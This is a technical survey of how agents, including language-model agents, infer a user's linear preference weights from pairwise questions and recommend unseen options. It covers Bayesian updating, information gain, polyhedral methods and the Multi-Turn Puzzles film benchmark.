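# Learning a user's preferences by asking pairwise questions: how language-model agents infer weights and apply them to unseen options

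## The task: learning a user's hidden weights from a few either-or questions

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they value, usually so that someone or something else can choose for them. In one much-studied version, every question is a choice between two options. A recommender system, or more recently a language-model agent, asks a few of these questions, estimates what the user cares about, and then has to pick a good option from a list that the questions didn't cover.

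The standard model of the user is a piece of arithmetic. Each option comes with attribute scores, numbers saying how much of a given quality it has: for a film, perhaps its pace or its visual detail. The user attaches a weight to each attribute, and the list of those weights, the weight vector, stays hidden from the agent. The value of an option to the user, its utility, is the sum of weight times attribute score:

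u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This linear utility is a fairly strong assumption. Each attribute counts independently of the others, so the model doesn't fit a user who enjoys a fast pace only when there is little dialogue. It also doesn't fit a user whose liking for dialogue rises up to a point and then falls. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, concede that linearity may be too restrictive when the attributes are observable catalogue properties. They are more comfortable with it when a recommender has learned its own numerical description of the items.

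The agent can read the attribute scores but has to infer the weights, and it can do so only by asking pairwise questions. Each question asks whether the user prefers one option to another, and the user answers yes, no or no preference. The agent has a fixed budget of questions. Its belief is what it has concluded so far about the weights. A belief can be a single best-guess vector or a probability distribution over all the vectors the user might have, which also represents the agent's uncertainty. The starting belief, or prior, usually comes from experience with other users.

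The agent can ask only about seen options, and must judge the unseen options, which appear when the recommendation is due, from what it has learned about the user's weights. In the last step, the read-out, the agent scores every unseen option under its belief about the weights and recommends the highest-scoring one. This is easy in principle even when the belief is a distribution, because utility is linear in the weights, so an option's expected utility equals its utility under the average weights.

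A small made-up example shows the parts together. Let the attributes be pace, dialogue and visual detail, in that order, and let the user's hidden weights be (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). There are three seen films:

| Film | Pace | Dialogue | Visual detail | Utility to this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.26 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Film A's utility, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.74. The user answers yes when asked "A over B?" and no when asked "B over C?" The agent sees the three columns of scores and the user's answers, but never the last column.

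How reliably the user answers is a separate modelling choice. Vendrov and colleagues distinguish a noiseless user, who always picks the option with the higher utility, from a logistic user, who usually does but errs more often when the utilities are close. For two options, the logistic version is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. A temperature parameter sets how error-prone the user is.

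There is also more than one way to score the recommendation. Vendrov and colleagues use regret, the gap in utility between the recommended option and the best one available. Another measure, normalized rank, is the recommended option's position in the user's true ordering, scaled so that 0 is the best and 1 the worst. If the agent picked C from the three films above, the regret would be 0.27 and the normalized rank 0.5. Normalized rank doesn't reflect the size of the gaps in utility. If C's utility had been 0.73, the regret would have been close to zero, but the normalized rank would still have been 0.5.

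### Where the set-up comes from

This task predates language models. Decision analysts were eliciting people's utilities attribute by attribute in the 1970s, and the usual reference is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 work on multi-attribute utility theory. Marketing researchers reached a similar model through conjoint analysis, in which respondents rate or choose between product profiles and the analyst infers how much they value each feature. Netzer and Srinivasan note that older conjoint methods do not suit products with many attributes, because respondents struggle to take in so many at once.

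Computer scientists brought in explicit uncertainty about the user. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) noted that a rational decision on someone's behalf requires full knowledge of that person's utility function, which is often not feasible to acquire. Their procedure stops asking questions once the expected loss of utility from its recommendation falls below a set threshold. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gave the general reason why stopping early can be sensible. Some parts of a utility function affect the quality of the decision much more than others, so choosing what to ask is itself a decision problem, with a trade-off between the user's time and a better outcome. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner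 (2010) added the practical requirements that a system handle many attributes and noisy answers in real time and at scale, without burdening the user.

The problem has become more pressing as language models do more on people's behalf. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this gives a model no incentive to stay uncertain about a user's goals, because aiming for a single highly rated reply discourages clarifying questions. It develops an alternative called the assistance game, in which the user and assistant share one reward function but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Inferring a weight vector from pairwise questions is about the simplest case of this situation.

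Researchers have also applied this preference model to chatbots. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the options are answers from a fixed catalogue of chatbot personas, the hidden vector describes the user's preferences over their features, and the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) studies a platform that learns each user's tastes so it can send their prompts to the language model that suits them best. In a test with 200 simulated users, ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap to a router that was given each user's tastes. The gain was modest, but the platform compared the model it currently rated best with another chosen at random, rather than picking comparisons for what they would reveal.

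### The film task in Multi-Turn Puzzles

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a test for language models. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, contains five interactive puzzles, including film recommendation. A program plays the user and a fixed formula computes the score, so neither a human nor another model has to judge the result.

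In each episode, the model receives a table of 20 seen films, each scored on eight attributes: intellectual depth, visual detail, realism, emotional intensity, pace, dialogue focus, soundtrack presence and character complexity. The instructions state that the user's preference is a hidden linear function of these scores and that the user will always answer consistently with it. The model then asks ten questions, one at a time, in the form "Would you prefer watching A over B?" A noiseless simulated user replies Yes, No or No Preference. After the tenth answer, the model receives a table of 40 unseen films and must name the one this user would enjoy most.

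The score depends only on where that film stands in the user's true ordering of the 40. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), who later trained a small language model on the task, give the formula for normalized rank as (rank − 1)/39 in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. The best film scores 0, the fifth best about 0.10 and the worst 1, and a random pick averages 0.5. The benchmark converts this to a success rate, 100 × (1 − normalized rank), so that higher is better. A model that names the fifth-best film therefore scores about 90, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model found the best film.

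Badola and colleagues generate the films at random but cap the total of each film's attribute scores. The generator draws each film's cap from a set range, gives every attribute a minimum score, and then distributes the rest at random across the attributes. Without the cap, a film could have top scores on every attribute. Because the weights are never negative, that film would be the best choice for every user, and a model could recommend it without asking anything. The cap forces trade-offs, as in the example above, where the scores of A, B and C each add up to 1.

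It does not fully remove the shortcut. Because the budget varies from film to film, the average user slightly prefers films with larger totals, and a model that learned nothing from its questions could beat a random pick by choosing the largest total. How much it would gain depends on how widely the budgets vary.

The two sets of films also differ by design. Seen films have scores with fewer decimal places, and the generator sets a fraction of their attributes to a minimum value. This sparsity makes it easier to find two films that differ in only a few respects, and an answer about such a pair is easier to interpret. Unseen films have scores with more decimal places and, in Badola and colleagues' description, no sparsity. A model would thus have to apply what it learned from simplified films to more complicated ones.

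Li and colleagues worked from the public release of the test data, and their account of it differs from the benchmark paper on three points:

- They describe all the films, unseen ones included, as sparse in three attributes.
- They put the weights on a grid from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, where Badola and colleagues give a range from 0 to 1.
- They count 20 tables of films with 50 users each, where Badola and colleagues count 20 users and 50 sets of films. Either way there are 1,000 episodes.

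The description taken from the files is probably the safer one to use when interpreting scores on the released test set. The disagreement over sparsity matters somewhat because it affects how different the unseen films are from the ones the model asked about. The number of tables also matters a little because, with only 20 of them, one unusually easy or hard table affects 50 episodes.

Li and colleagues also changed the procedure in their own runs by giving the model both lists of films at the start. In the original task, the agent has to ask its questions without knowing anything about the candidate films. An agent that can see the candidates could, in principle, focus its questions on the weights that distinguish them.

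Ten questions are too few for an agent to expect to recover the weights exactly. Twenty seen films make 190 possible pairs, and eight weights with ten possible values each make 100 million possible users. Even if No Preference counts as a third answer, ten replies can form at most 59,049 different sequences, so each sequence would fit about 1,700 possible users on average. The third answer adds little in practice because exact ties are rare. Li and colleagues count 1,134 among the 190,000 pairs in the test set. But the agent only has to tell 40 films apart, which is easier. Boutilier's argument suggests that some weights will matter far more than others for this task.

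### Two variants for training

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the film task for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and a reward strengthens whatever worked. They split the film task into two linked tasks, each with 700 training and 300 test episodes.

In the first, preference estimation, the agent's final output is the weight vector itself. The agent sees a set of reference films (ten during training) and has up to ten turns. On each turn it must write down its current guess at the weights and its next question, and the user replies Yes, No or Equal. When the agent is confident, it may stop and submit a final vector. Because the agent states a guess every turn, an observer can follow its belief as it develops instead of inferring it from the final choice.

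Zou and colleagues score the agent's final vector by its cosine similarity to the true one, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way regardless of their lengths. Length can be ignored because doubling every weight changes neither a noiseless user's answers nor the recommendations. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode, which is 1 if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.88 and 0 otherwise. This threshold is a compromise, since Zou and colleagues found that a low one rewards almost every estimate and so fails to single out good ones, while one as high as 0.95 gives rewards too rarely for the model to learn from.

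An agent can pass this test without learning anything about the user, because vectors without negative entries tend to point in broadly similar directions. In the three-film example, an agent that asks nothing and guesses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the true weights and would pass. But that guess gives A, B and C a utility of 0.5 each, so the agent has no basis for recommending one over another. The problem also occurs outside this convenient example. In the eight-attribute film episodes that Li and colleagues generated for training, the starting belief, with all weights equal, already had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true weights.

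The second task, movie recommendation, adds the read-out. The agent has up to five turns, half as many as in preference estimation. On the last turn it receives a list of unseen films and must use its latest weight guess to score each one and name the best. Zou and colleagues spell out the arithmetic in their instructions. Their worked example takes a guess of (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and three films, computes utilities of 1.22, 0.65 and 1.11, and picks the first. The benchmark gives the model only a reminder to reason about the user's linear preference function, so the model must work out the procedure itself.

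Zou and colleagues score more strictly than the benchmark does. They count only an exact match with the user's favourite, so a second-best film scores nothing, whereas the second best of 40 would score 97 out of 100 on the benchmark's scale. Both tasks derive from the same puzzle, but Li and colleagues decline to compare their results with those of Zou and colleagues because the films, the number of questions and the scoring rule all differ.

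## What one answer reveals and how the weights are revised

Suppose the user always answers consistently with the hidden weights and prefers A to B. Then A has the higher utility. Because utility is linear, the gap between the two utilities depends only on how the options' attribute scores differ. If w is the weight vector and d = A − B is the list of those differences, the answer means that

w · d > 0

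where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A no reverses the inequality, and No Preference turns it into an equation, w · d = 0.

Each possible weight vector is a point in a space with one axis per attribute, and the points where w · d = 0 form a plane through the origin. (With eight attributes this plane has seven dimensions, but the reasoning is the same.) A yes keeps the points on one side of the plane, called a half-space, and rules out the rest. The vectors consistent with every answer so far form what learning theorists call the version space. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes learning as a series of cuts through this space, which ideally leave only a small region around the true weights.

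### The example, answer by answer

The user in the three-film example has hidden weights of (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) for pace, dialogue and visual detail. Suppose the agent now asks about all three pairs and starts by treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The possible weight vectors then fill a cube.

| Answer | Attribute difference | What it implies | Share of the cube left | Average of the vectors left |
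|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | | 100% | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| A over B: yes | (0.8, −0.8, 0) | w₁ > w₂ | 50% | (0.67, 0.33, 0.50) |
| B over C: no | (0.1, 0.8, −0.9) | 0.1w₁ + 0.8w₂ < 0.9w₃ | 31% | (0.62, 0.25, 0.65) |
| A over C: yes | (0.9, 0, −0.9) | w₁ > w₃ | 15% | (0.75, 0.25, 0.53) |

The second answer removes less than the first because it was more predictable. B is the dialogue-heavy film, and the first answer had already made a high weight on dialogue less likely. The third removes just over half of what was left and corrects the average, which after two answers still wrongly put visual detail slightly above pace. The final average has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the true weights.

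That is partly luck, because this user's weights happen to lie near the middle of the surviving region. Users with weights of (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.55) would have given the same three answers, although the first cares mostly about pace and the second cares about all three attributes almost equally. The first user would prefer an unseen film scoring (0.6, 0.4, 0) to one scoring (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the second user would have the opposite preference. The agent already knows the complete order of A, B and C, so no further question about those three films could separate these two users.

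The order of the questions also affects how many the agent needs to ask. If it had first compared A with C and B with C, it could have skipped comparing A with B, because A beats C and C beats B. More generally, if w · d is positive for several attribute differences d, it is also positive for any sum of positive multiples of them. These sums form a cone. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) uses this cone to work out which comparisons the earlier answers have already settled.

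The cone also covers options the agent never asked about. For example, two new films might score (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). They differ by (0.4, −0.4, 0), which is half of A − B, so the user's first answer already determines which one they prefer.

### What the answers leave open

A consistent user's answers can't reveal the scale of the weights, since doubling every weight changes no answer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, therefore fix the scale by convention, requiring the weights either to add up to 1 or to form a vector of length 1. Fixing the scale removes few possibilities in the film task, because the 100 million possible weight vectors point in about 99.5 million distinct directions.

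A more serious gap appears when the seen options don't vary enough. If every seen film had the same soundtrack score, each attribute difference would have a zero for soundtrack, and the agent could learn nothing about that weight. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the general condition for noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Two weight vectors produce the same choice probabilities whenever they differ by a vector at right angles to every attribute difference in the questions. The attribute differences must therefore span the whole space to determine the weights. Questions to a user who answers without noise need the same variety, and even then the answers give only inequalities on the weights.

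The three-film example fails this condition. Each film's scores add up to 1, so the entries of every attribute difference add up to 0. Adding 0.1 to all three weights would raise every film's utility by 0.1 and change no answer, so the agent can't learn how much this user values having more of everything. That is harmless as long as the unseen films also total 1, but it could matter if one of them has a larger total. The films in Multi-Turn Puzzles have varying totals, so an agent can learn something about how much the user values a higher total, though only a little if the totals vary only slightly.

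The number of seen options also limits what the answers can reveal, because n films provide at most n − 1 independent differences. Twenty films are enough for eight attributes. Zou and colleagues also tested agents with as few as five reference films, which can cover at most four of the eight directions. The agent has to rely on its prior for the other four.

### Counting the information

An answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of the film task's 10⁸ weight vectors takes log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits, while identifying one film out of 40 takes about 5.3 bits. Ten yes-or-no answers supply at most 10 bits, nearly twice the number needed to identify a film.

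That margin is smaller than it looks, because the agent gets the full ten bits only if both answers to every question are equally likely. A question whose answer the agent can predict with 90% confidence yields 0.47 bits on average. In the example, the second answer gave 0.67 bits, and all three together gave 2.8. Some of those bits will also not affect the recommendation, as Boutilier's argument implies.

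An exact tie is much more informative because it confines the weights to the plane itself. Ties make up about 0.6% of the seen pairs in the film task, so a typical tie gives roughly 7.4 bits, more than seven ordinary answers.

The same kind of counting applies when the weights can take any value and the agent only needs to estimate them to within a distance ε. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to n log(1/ε), where n is the number of attributes. With eight attributes, seven directions remain once the scale is fixed. Halving the error in all seven multiplies the number of vectors the agent must tell apart by 2⁷, so each halving requires about seven more yes/no answers.

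### Rules for revising the belief

The simplest rule discards every weight vector that conflicts with an answer. If yᵢ is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, the agent keeps w only if yᵢ(w · dᵢ) > 0 for every question i. The table above uses this rule, which is also the correct Bayesian update for a noiseless user. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) states the underlying assumption that neither the user's response nor the record of it contains an error. If either does, the agent may permanently discard the true weights.

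Zilberstein and colleagues relax the rule with a tolerance δ. A preference for A then implies only that w · d ≥ −δ, and an answer of "too close to call" implies that w · d lies between −δ and δ. The tolerance makes small errors in the answers less likely to rule out the true weights, but each answer also rules out less of the region. For a single estimate, the method uses the analytic centre of the surviving region, a point well away from all the boundaries. Before the first question, that point gives every attribute equal weight.

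#### Bayesian updating with the Bradley–Terry model

A Bayesian agent reweights the candidates, so that none is ruled out by a single answer. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer₁ | w) × P(answer₂ | w) × …

where P(w) is the prior. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability of each answer:

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d / τ))

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the user's choices become noiseless. At τ = 0.1, the user in the example would choose A over B with probability 0.99, A over C with probability 0.94 and C over B with probability 0.89. At τ = 1, the probability of choosing A over B falls to 0.62.

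Another candidate set of weights, (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), scores film B above film A by 0.16. The discarding rule eliminates this candidate as soon as the user says yes to "A over B?" The Bradley–Terry model with τ = 0.1 keeps it, because a user with those weights would still say yes with probability 0.17. The answer therefore shifts the odds between the two candidates by a factor of about six in favour of the true weights, and later answers could shift them back.

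*The Missing Coefficients* points out that the Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on w/τ, the weights divided by the temperature, so doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent therefore can't tell a user with stronger preferences from one who answers more carefully. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes their scale, so the agent can estimate both the weights and the temperature from sufficiently varied questions.

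#### Two approximations

Computing an exact posterior over eight weights takes a lot of computation, so the agent can approximate it with a large sample of candidate vectors, called particles. The agent draws them from the prior, multiplies each one's importance by the probability it assigns to the observed answer, and uses the weighted average as its estimate. Vendrov and colleagues use samples of this kind to choose questions. For the film task, Li and colleagues use 200,000 particles as a near-exact reference. If every answer ruled out half of them, about 200 would remain after ten questions, still enough for a reasonable average. This method takes 54 seconds per episode, compared with 3.3 for their faster method.

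That faster method is variational, meaning that it restricts the belief to a convenient family of distributions and looks for the best member. Li and colleagues give each weight its own bell curve, described by a mean and a spread, so the whole belief takes 16 numbers. A logistic transformation keeps the weights between 0 and 0.9. After each answer, the agent chooses the distribution q that maximizes

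E_q[log P(answer | w)] − KL(q ‖ previous belief)

The first term is larger when q puts more probability on weight vectors that make the answer likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the previous belief. If q could take any shape, the optimal q would be exactly the Bayesian posterior.

Separate bell curves can't represent correlations between weights, which matter for pairwise answers. In the example, "A over B" means that pace outweighs dialogue, so if the weight on pace turns out to be low, the weight on dialogue must be lower still. In the exact belief, the two weights then have a correlation of 0.5. The variational belief can raise one mean and lower the other, but it can't represent this link. Each update starts from the previous approximation, so such losses can build up. Li and colleagues also have this agent treat No Preference as uninformative,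 so it learns nothing from ties, which are rare but valuable.

#### The linear-Gaussian step

Zou and colleagues needed a standard against which to judge how language models revise their estimates. They couldn't observe an ideal Bayesian update, so they used a simpler formula in its place:

w′ = w + K d (o − w · d), with K = σ₀² / (σ₀²|d|² + σ²)

Here o is +1 if the user prefers A and −1 if the user prefers B, |d| is the length of the attribute difference, σ₀² is the variance representing uncertainty about the weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answer. Zou and colleagues set both variances to 1. Engineers use the same formula to correct an estimate after a noisy measurement. The term in brackets is the gap between the measured value and the predicted one, and K controls how far the estimate moves.

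Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the predicted utility gap between A and B is 0. The squared length of d is 1.28, so K is 1/2.28, or about 0.44. A yes raises the weight on pace by 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.35 and lowers the weight on dialogue by the same amount, giving about (0.85, 0.15, 0.50), which is close to the true weights of (0.8, 0.2, 0.5).

But suppose the agent asks the same question again. A noiseless user must repeat the answer, so the agent learns nothing new, yet the formula moves the estimate again:

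| Times the user has said yes to "A over B?" | Estimated weights | Estimated utility gap (true value 0.48) | Squared distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.15, 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.50) | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Without limit | (1.125, −0.125, 0.50) | 1 | 0.21 |

If the user repeats the same answer enough times, the estimate ends up further from the truth than it was before the first question. Discarding inconsistent vectors avoids this problem, because the exact average stays at (0.67, 0.33, 0.50) however often the user repeats the answer.

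### Treating a yes as a measurement

The problem comes from coding a yes as +1. The formula then treats the answer as a report that A's utility is about 1 higher than B's, but a yes only means that the utility gap is greater than zero. Repeating the question therefore pulls the estimated gap towards 1, whatever its true size. If the estimated gap is already above 1, a yes moves the weights towards B, although the agent predicted the answer correctly.

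Part of the error comes from keeping K fixed. The textbook version of the method also reduces its uncertainty after each measurement, so later answers have less effect. In the example, it would give (0.95, 0.05, 0.50) after the second yes. This slows the drift but doesn't change the end point.

The formula is therefore a rough standard for ideal updating, and it is least reliable when an agent asks redundant questions. Zou and colleagues measure a model's error by comparing the squared distance from the true weights after the model's own update with the squared distance after the formula's update. When the formula's update moves the estimate away from the true weights, a model that sensibly left its estimate unchanged would appear to do better than the ideal.

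Bayesian updating with a Bradley–Terry likelihood can make a milder version of the same mistake. Vendrov and colleagues assume that, given the weights, each answer is independent of the others, so a second yes to "A over B?" multiplies the odds against the rival candidate by six again, to about 35 to 1. That update is correct for a person who makes random errors each time, but not for a program that always gives the same answer. The mistake is milder because candidates that already predict a confident yes gain almost nothing from another one. Still, Li and colleagues report that a pair their agent has already asked about still looks informative under this likelihood, so the agent sometimes wastes a turn on it.

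### How many comparisons learning takes

Ge and colleagues study how many comparisons a learner needs, which depends on its goal. One goal is to predict which of two new options the user really prefers, when the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones. A harder goal is to recover the weights to within a distance ε. The learner may either have to accept the pairs it is given (passive learning) or be able to choose them (active learning).

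| Goal | Pairs arrive from a fixed source | Learner chooses the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict preferences, no noise | Learnable from any source | Learnable |
| Predict preferences, noisy answers | Not efficiently learnable from every source; learnable from well-behaved ones | Learnable under conditions on the noise |
| Recover weights, no noise | Impossible from some sources | Learnable |
| Recover weights, noisy answers | Learnable under Bradley–Terry if the pairs cover every direction | Learnable by repeating questions |

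Passive prediction is relatively easy without noise. The learner has to find which side of a plane each attribute difference falls on, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes divided by the permitted error rate. With noise, that number can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks if the source keeps supplying near-ties, because the Bradley–Terry user answers them almost at random. Ge and colleagues restore efficient learning by requiring the pairs to be well spread out, so that near-ties are uncommon.

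Passive learning can fail to recover the weights even when every answer is correct. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, one option in every pair scores higher on every attribute. Since the weights are never negative, every user gives the same answers, and asking more questions doesn't help distinguish one user from another. A learner could predict these answers perfectly while knowing nothing about the weights. The cap on total scores in Multi-Turn Puzzles makes such pairs less common.

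Noise can help here because the size of the utility gap in those lopsided pairs can be estimated from how often the user picks the better option. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user does so 73% of the time if the gap equals the temperature and 88% of the time if it is twice the temperature. A noiseless user would pick the better option every time, whatever the size of the gap. The estimate works only if the noise model is correct and the errors are independent.

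Even then, the learner needs pairs that vary in every direction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the error of the best-fitting weights under the Bradley–Terry model, but it counts error in each direction according to how much the compared options differed along it. In a direction with no variation, the estimate can be wrong by any amount without affecting the bound. Ge and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of noise models. They show that the bound limits the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights only when the data have some minimum variation in every direction.

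Ge and colleagues' algorithm chooses its own questions. When the answers contain no noise, it runs a binary search along each direction in turn, constructing pairs of options whose planes each cut the surviving region roughly in half. The number of questions grows with m log(√m/ε), where m is the number of attributes. For eight attributes and ε = 0.1, with weights that add up to 1, the count in their proof is about 26 before constant factors, well over the film task's budget of ten questions.

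When answers are noisy, the algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions depends on 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the utility gap is only ε/√(m − 1). For the same eight attributes and the same ε, this factor is about 115 if the Bradley–Terry temperature is 0.1 and about 11,200 if it is 1. No person would answer the same question that many times, so the theorem is better read as showing that the task is possible than as a practical method.

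Simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that the gap between passive and active learning is large in practice. They used six attributes, 20 random weight vectors and a limit of 250 questions. Random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within that limit, while a method that cuts through the analytic centre of the surviving region needed up to about 50. This is mostly because, once the surviving region is small, the plane for a random question will probably miss it, so the earlier answers already determine the answer. In the same simulations, a version of Ge and colleagues' binary search needed among the fewest questions when the answers were noiseless, but lost the most accuracy when they were noisy.

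An agent in the film task falls between the passive and active cases. It can choose its questions, but only from 190 existing pairs, whereas Ge and colleagues' active learner can invent any pair it needs. It also doesn't need to recover the weights if it can predict preferences correctly. However, the guarantee for prediction applies to new pairs from the same source, and the benchmark's seen and unseen films come from different sources. Accurate weights don't have this limitation, because if the estimate is within ε of the true vector, its error about any option's utility is at most ε times the length of that option's score vector.

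Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that an agent could find the best option without learning the weights if it were allowed to ask the user about the options themselves. When every attribute is either present or absent, this takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the square of the number of attributes, even if the list of options is enormous. All these results depend heavily on utility being linear. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility is only assumed to rise with each attribute, finding the option with the highest combined utility for just two users can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

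## Choosing the next question

In the film task, the agent has only ten turns, and on each it can choose from 190 pairs. One common approach is to calculate the expected information gain for each pair, which is how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the weights on average, and then ask about the pair with the highest value. Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty in bits. A belief spread evenly over two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, over four it has 2 bits, and over eight it has 3 bits.

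EIG(question) = H[belief now] − average of H[belief after the answer]

The average runs over the possible answers, each weighted by the probability the agent currently gives it.

Suppose the user in the three-film example answers without error, and the agent has narrowed the user's weights down to four equally likely vectors. The agent's belief then has an entropy of 2 bits.

| Possible weights (pace, dialogue, visual detail) | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
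|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | yes | no | yes |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | no | yes | yes |
| (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) | no | yes | yes |
| **Split** | 2–2 | 3–1 | 4–0 |
| **Expected information gain** | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0 |

Either answer to "A over B?" leaves two of the four candidates, so the question gives 1 bit of information. The information from "B over C?" depends on the answer. A no, which has a probability of ¼, leaves one candidate and gives 2 bits. A yes leaves three candidates and gives 0.42 bits, so the question gives 0.81 bits on average. All four candidates predict the same answer to "A over C?", so asking it gives no information.

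There is an equivalent formula that is usually easier to compute:

EIG(question) = H[predicted answer] − average of H[answer, if the weights were known]

This version measures uncertainty about the answer, which has two or three possible values, instead of uncertainty about the weights, which have 100 million. The second term is the part of the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the user's weights. When the user never errs, that term is zero, and the information gain is just the entropy of the predicted answer. If p is the probability of a yes, this is

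−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 1 bit for p = ½, 0.81 for p = ¾ and 0 for p = 1, as in the table. With certain answers, then, the best question is the one that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly.

### Noisy answers and uncertainty sampling

The second term matters once users make mistakes. If two films have identical attribute scores, a Bradley–Terry user chooses between them at random, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. But the choice would be just as random if the agent knew the weights, so the second term is also 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. For "A over B?" in the table, a temperature of 0.1 reduces the expected gain from 1 bit to 0.71 bits.

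Uncertainty sampling is a simpler rule that leaves out the second term of information gain. The agent asks the question whose predicted answer is closest to fifty-fifty. For yes-or-no questions to a user who never errs, this picks the same question as information gain if the agent predicts the answer from its whole belief about the user's weights. With a noisy user, it can lead the agent to ask questions that the user answers almost at random.

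Li and colleagues simplify further by having the agent predict the answer from its average weights alone. The agent therefore asks about the two films whose utilities are closest under those weights. This takes little computation, but it ignores how much the predicted answer varies across the possible weight vectors.

### Cutting the remaining region in half

Marketing researchers reached a similar rule through geometry. A consistent user's answers confine the weights to a region with flat sides, a polyhedron. If every point in the region is equally likely, a question whose plane cuts the region's volume in half gives exactly 1 bit of information. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) built an adaptive questionnaire on this idea in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. They applied it to the design of executive education programmes, with 354 people choosing online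 among four service profiles at a time.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, set out how the pairwise version works:

1. Find the analytic centre of the region.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the region and take its longest axis, roughly the direction in which the weights are least certain.
3. Find the two points where this axis meets the boundary of the region. They represent two possible users with quite different tastes.
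4. Design one product for each of these users, making it as attractive to that user as possible while capping its utility to a user at the centre.

A user whose weights lie at the centre is then roughly indifferent between the two products, so the plane passes close to the centre and cuts across the longest axis. Information gain does not depend on the region's shape. Two cuts may both halve the volume and so give 1 bit each, but one might leave a long, thin region in which some weights are still very uncertain.

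The method works well in practice, but Wei and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it always narrows the region to a single point. An optimization chooses the products, so the plane may not be perpendicular to the axis, and successive planes can be almost parallel. Their alternative fixes the planes first and then constructs pairs of products to match. In each round, it makes n − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region, where n is the number of attributes. This guarantees that each round multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(n − 1)).

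With eight attributes, seven questions therefore shrink the radius by at least 7%. Halving it could take nine rounds, or 63 questions. That is the worst case, and in simulations the new method converged about as well as the old one. The new method also relies on inventing products, whereas the agent in the film task must use existing pairs.

#### Allowing for wrong answers

In a polyhedral method, once a wrong answer eliminates the true weights, every later question is about the wrong region. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2019) notes that the method performs worse when errors are frequent. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

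*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007) accounts for response errors in the belief. An answer shifts probability towards one side of the plane without ruling out the other, so the belief becomes a mixture of polyhedra. But the number of polyhedra can grow very quickly. Ten answers, each right or wrong, give 1,024 combinations, although many of them would correspond to no possible user.

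Bertsimas and O'Hair instead allow a limited number of past answers to be wrong. They keep a weight vector if it conflicts with no more than that many answers. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) consider this too cautious because it allows for very unlikely errors, and they set a joint limit on the size of the errors.

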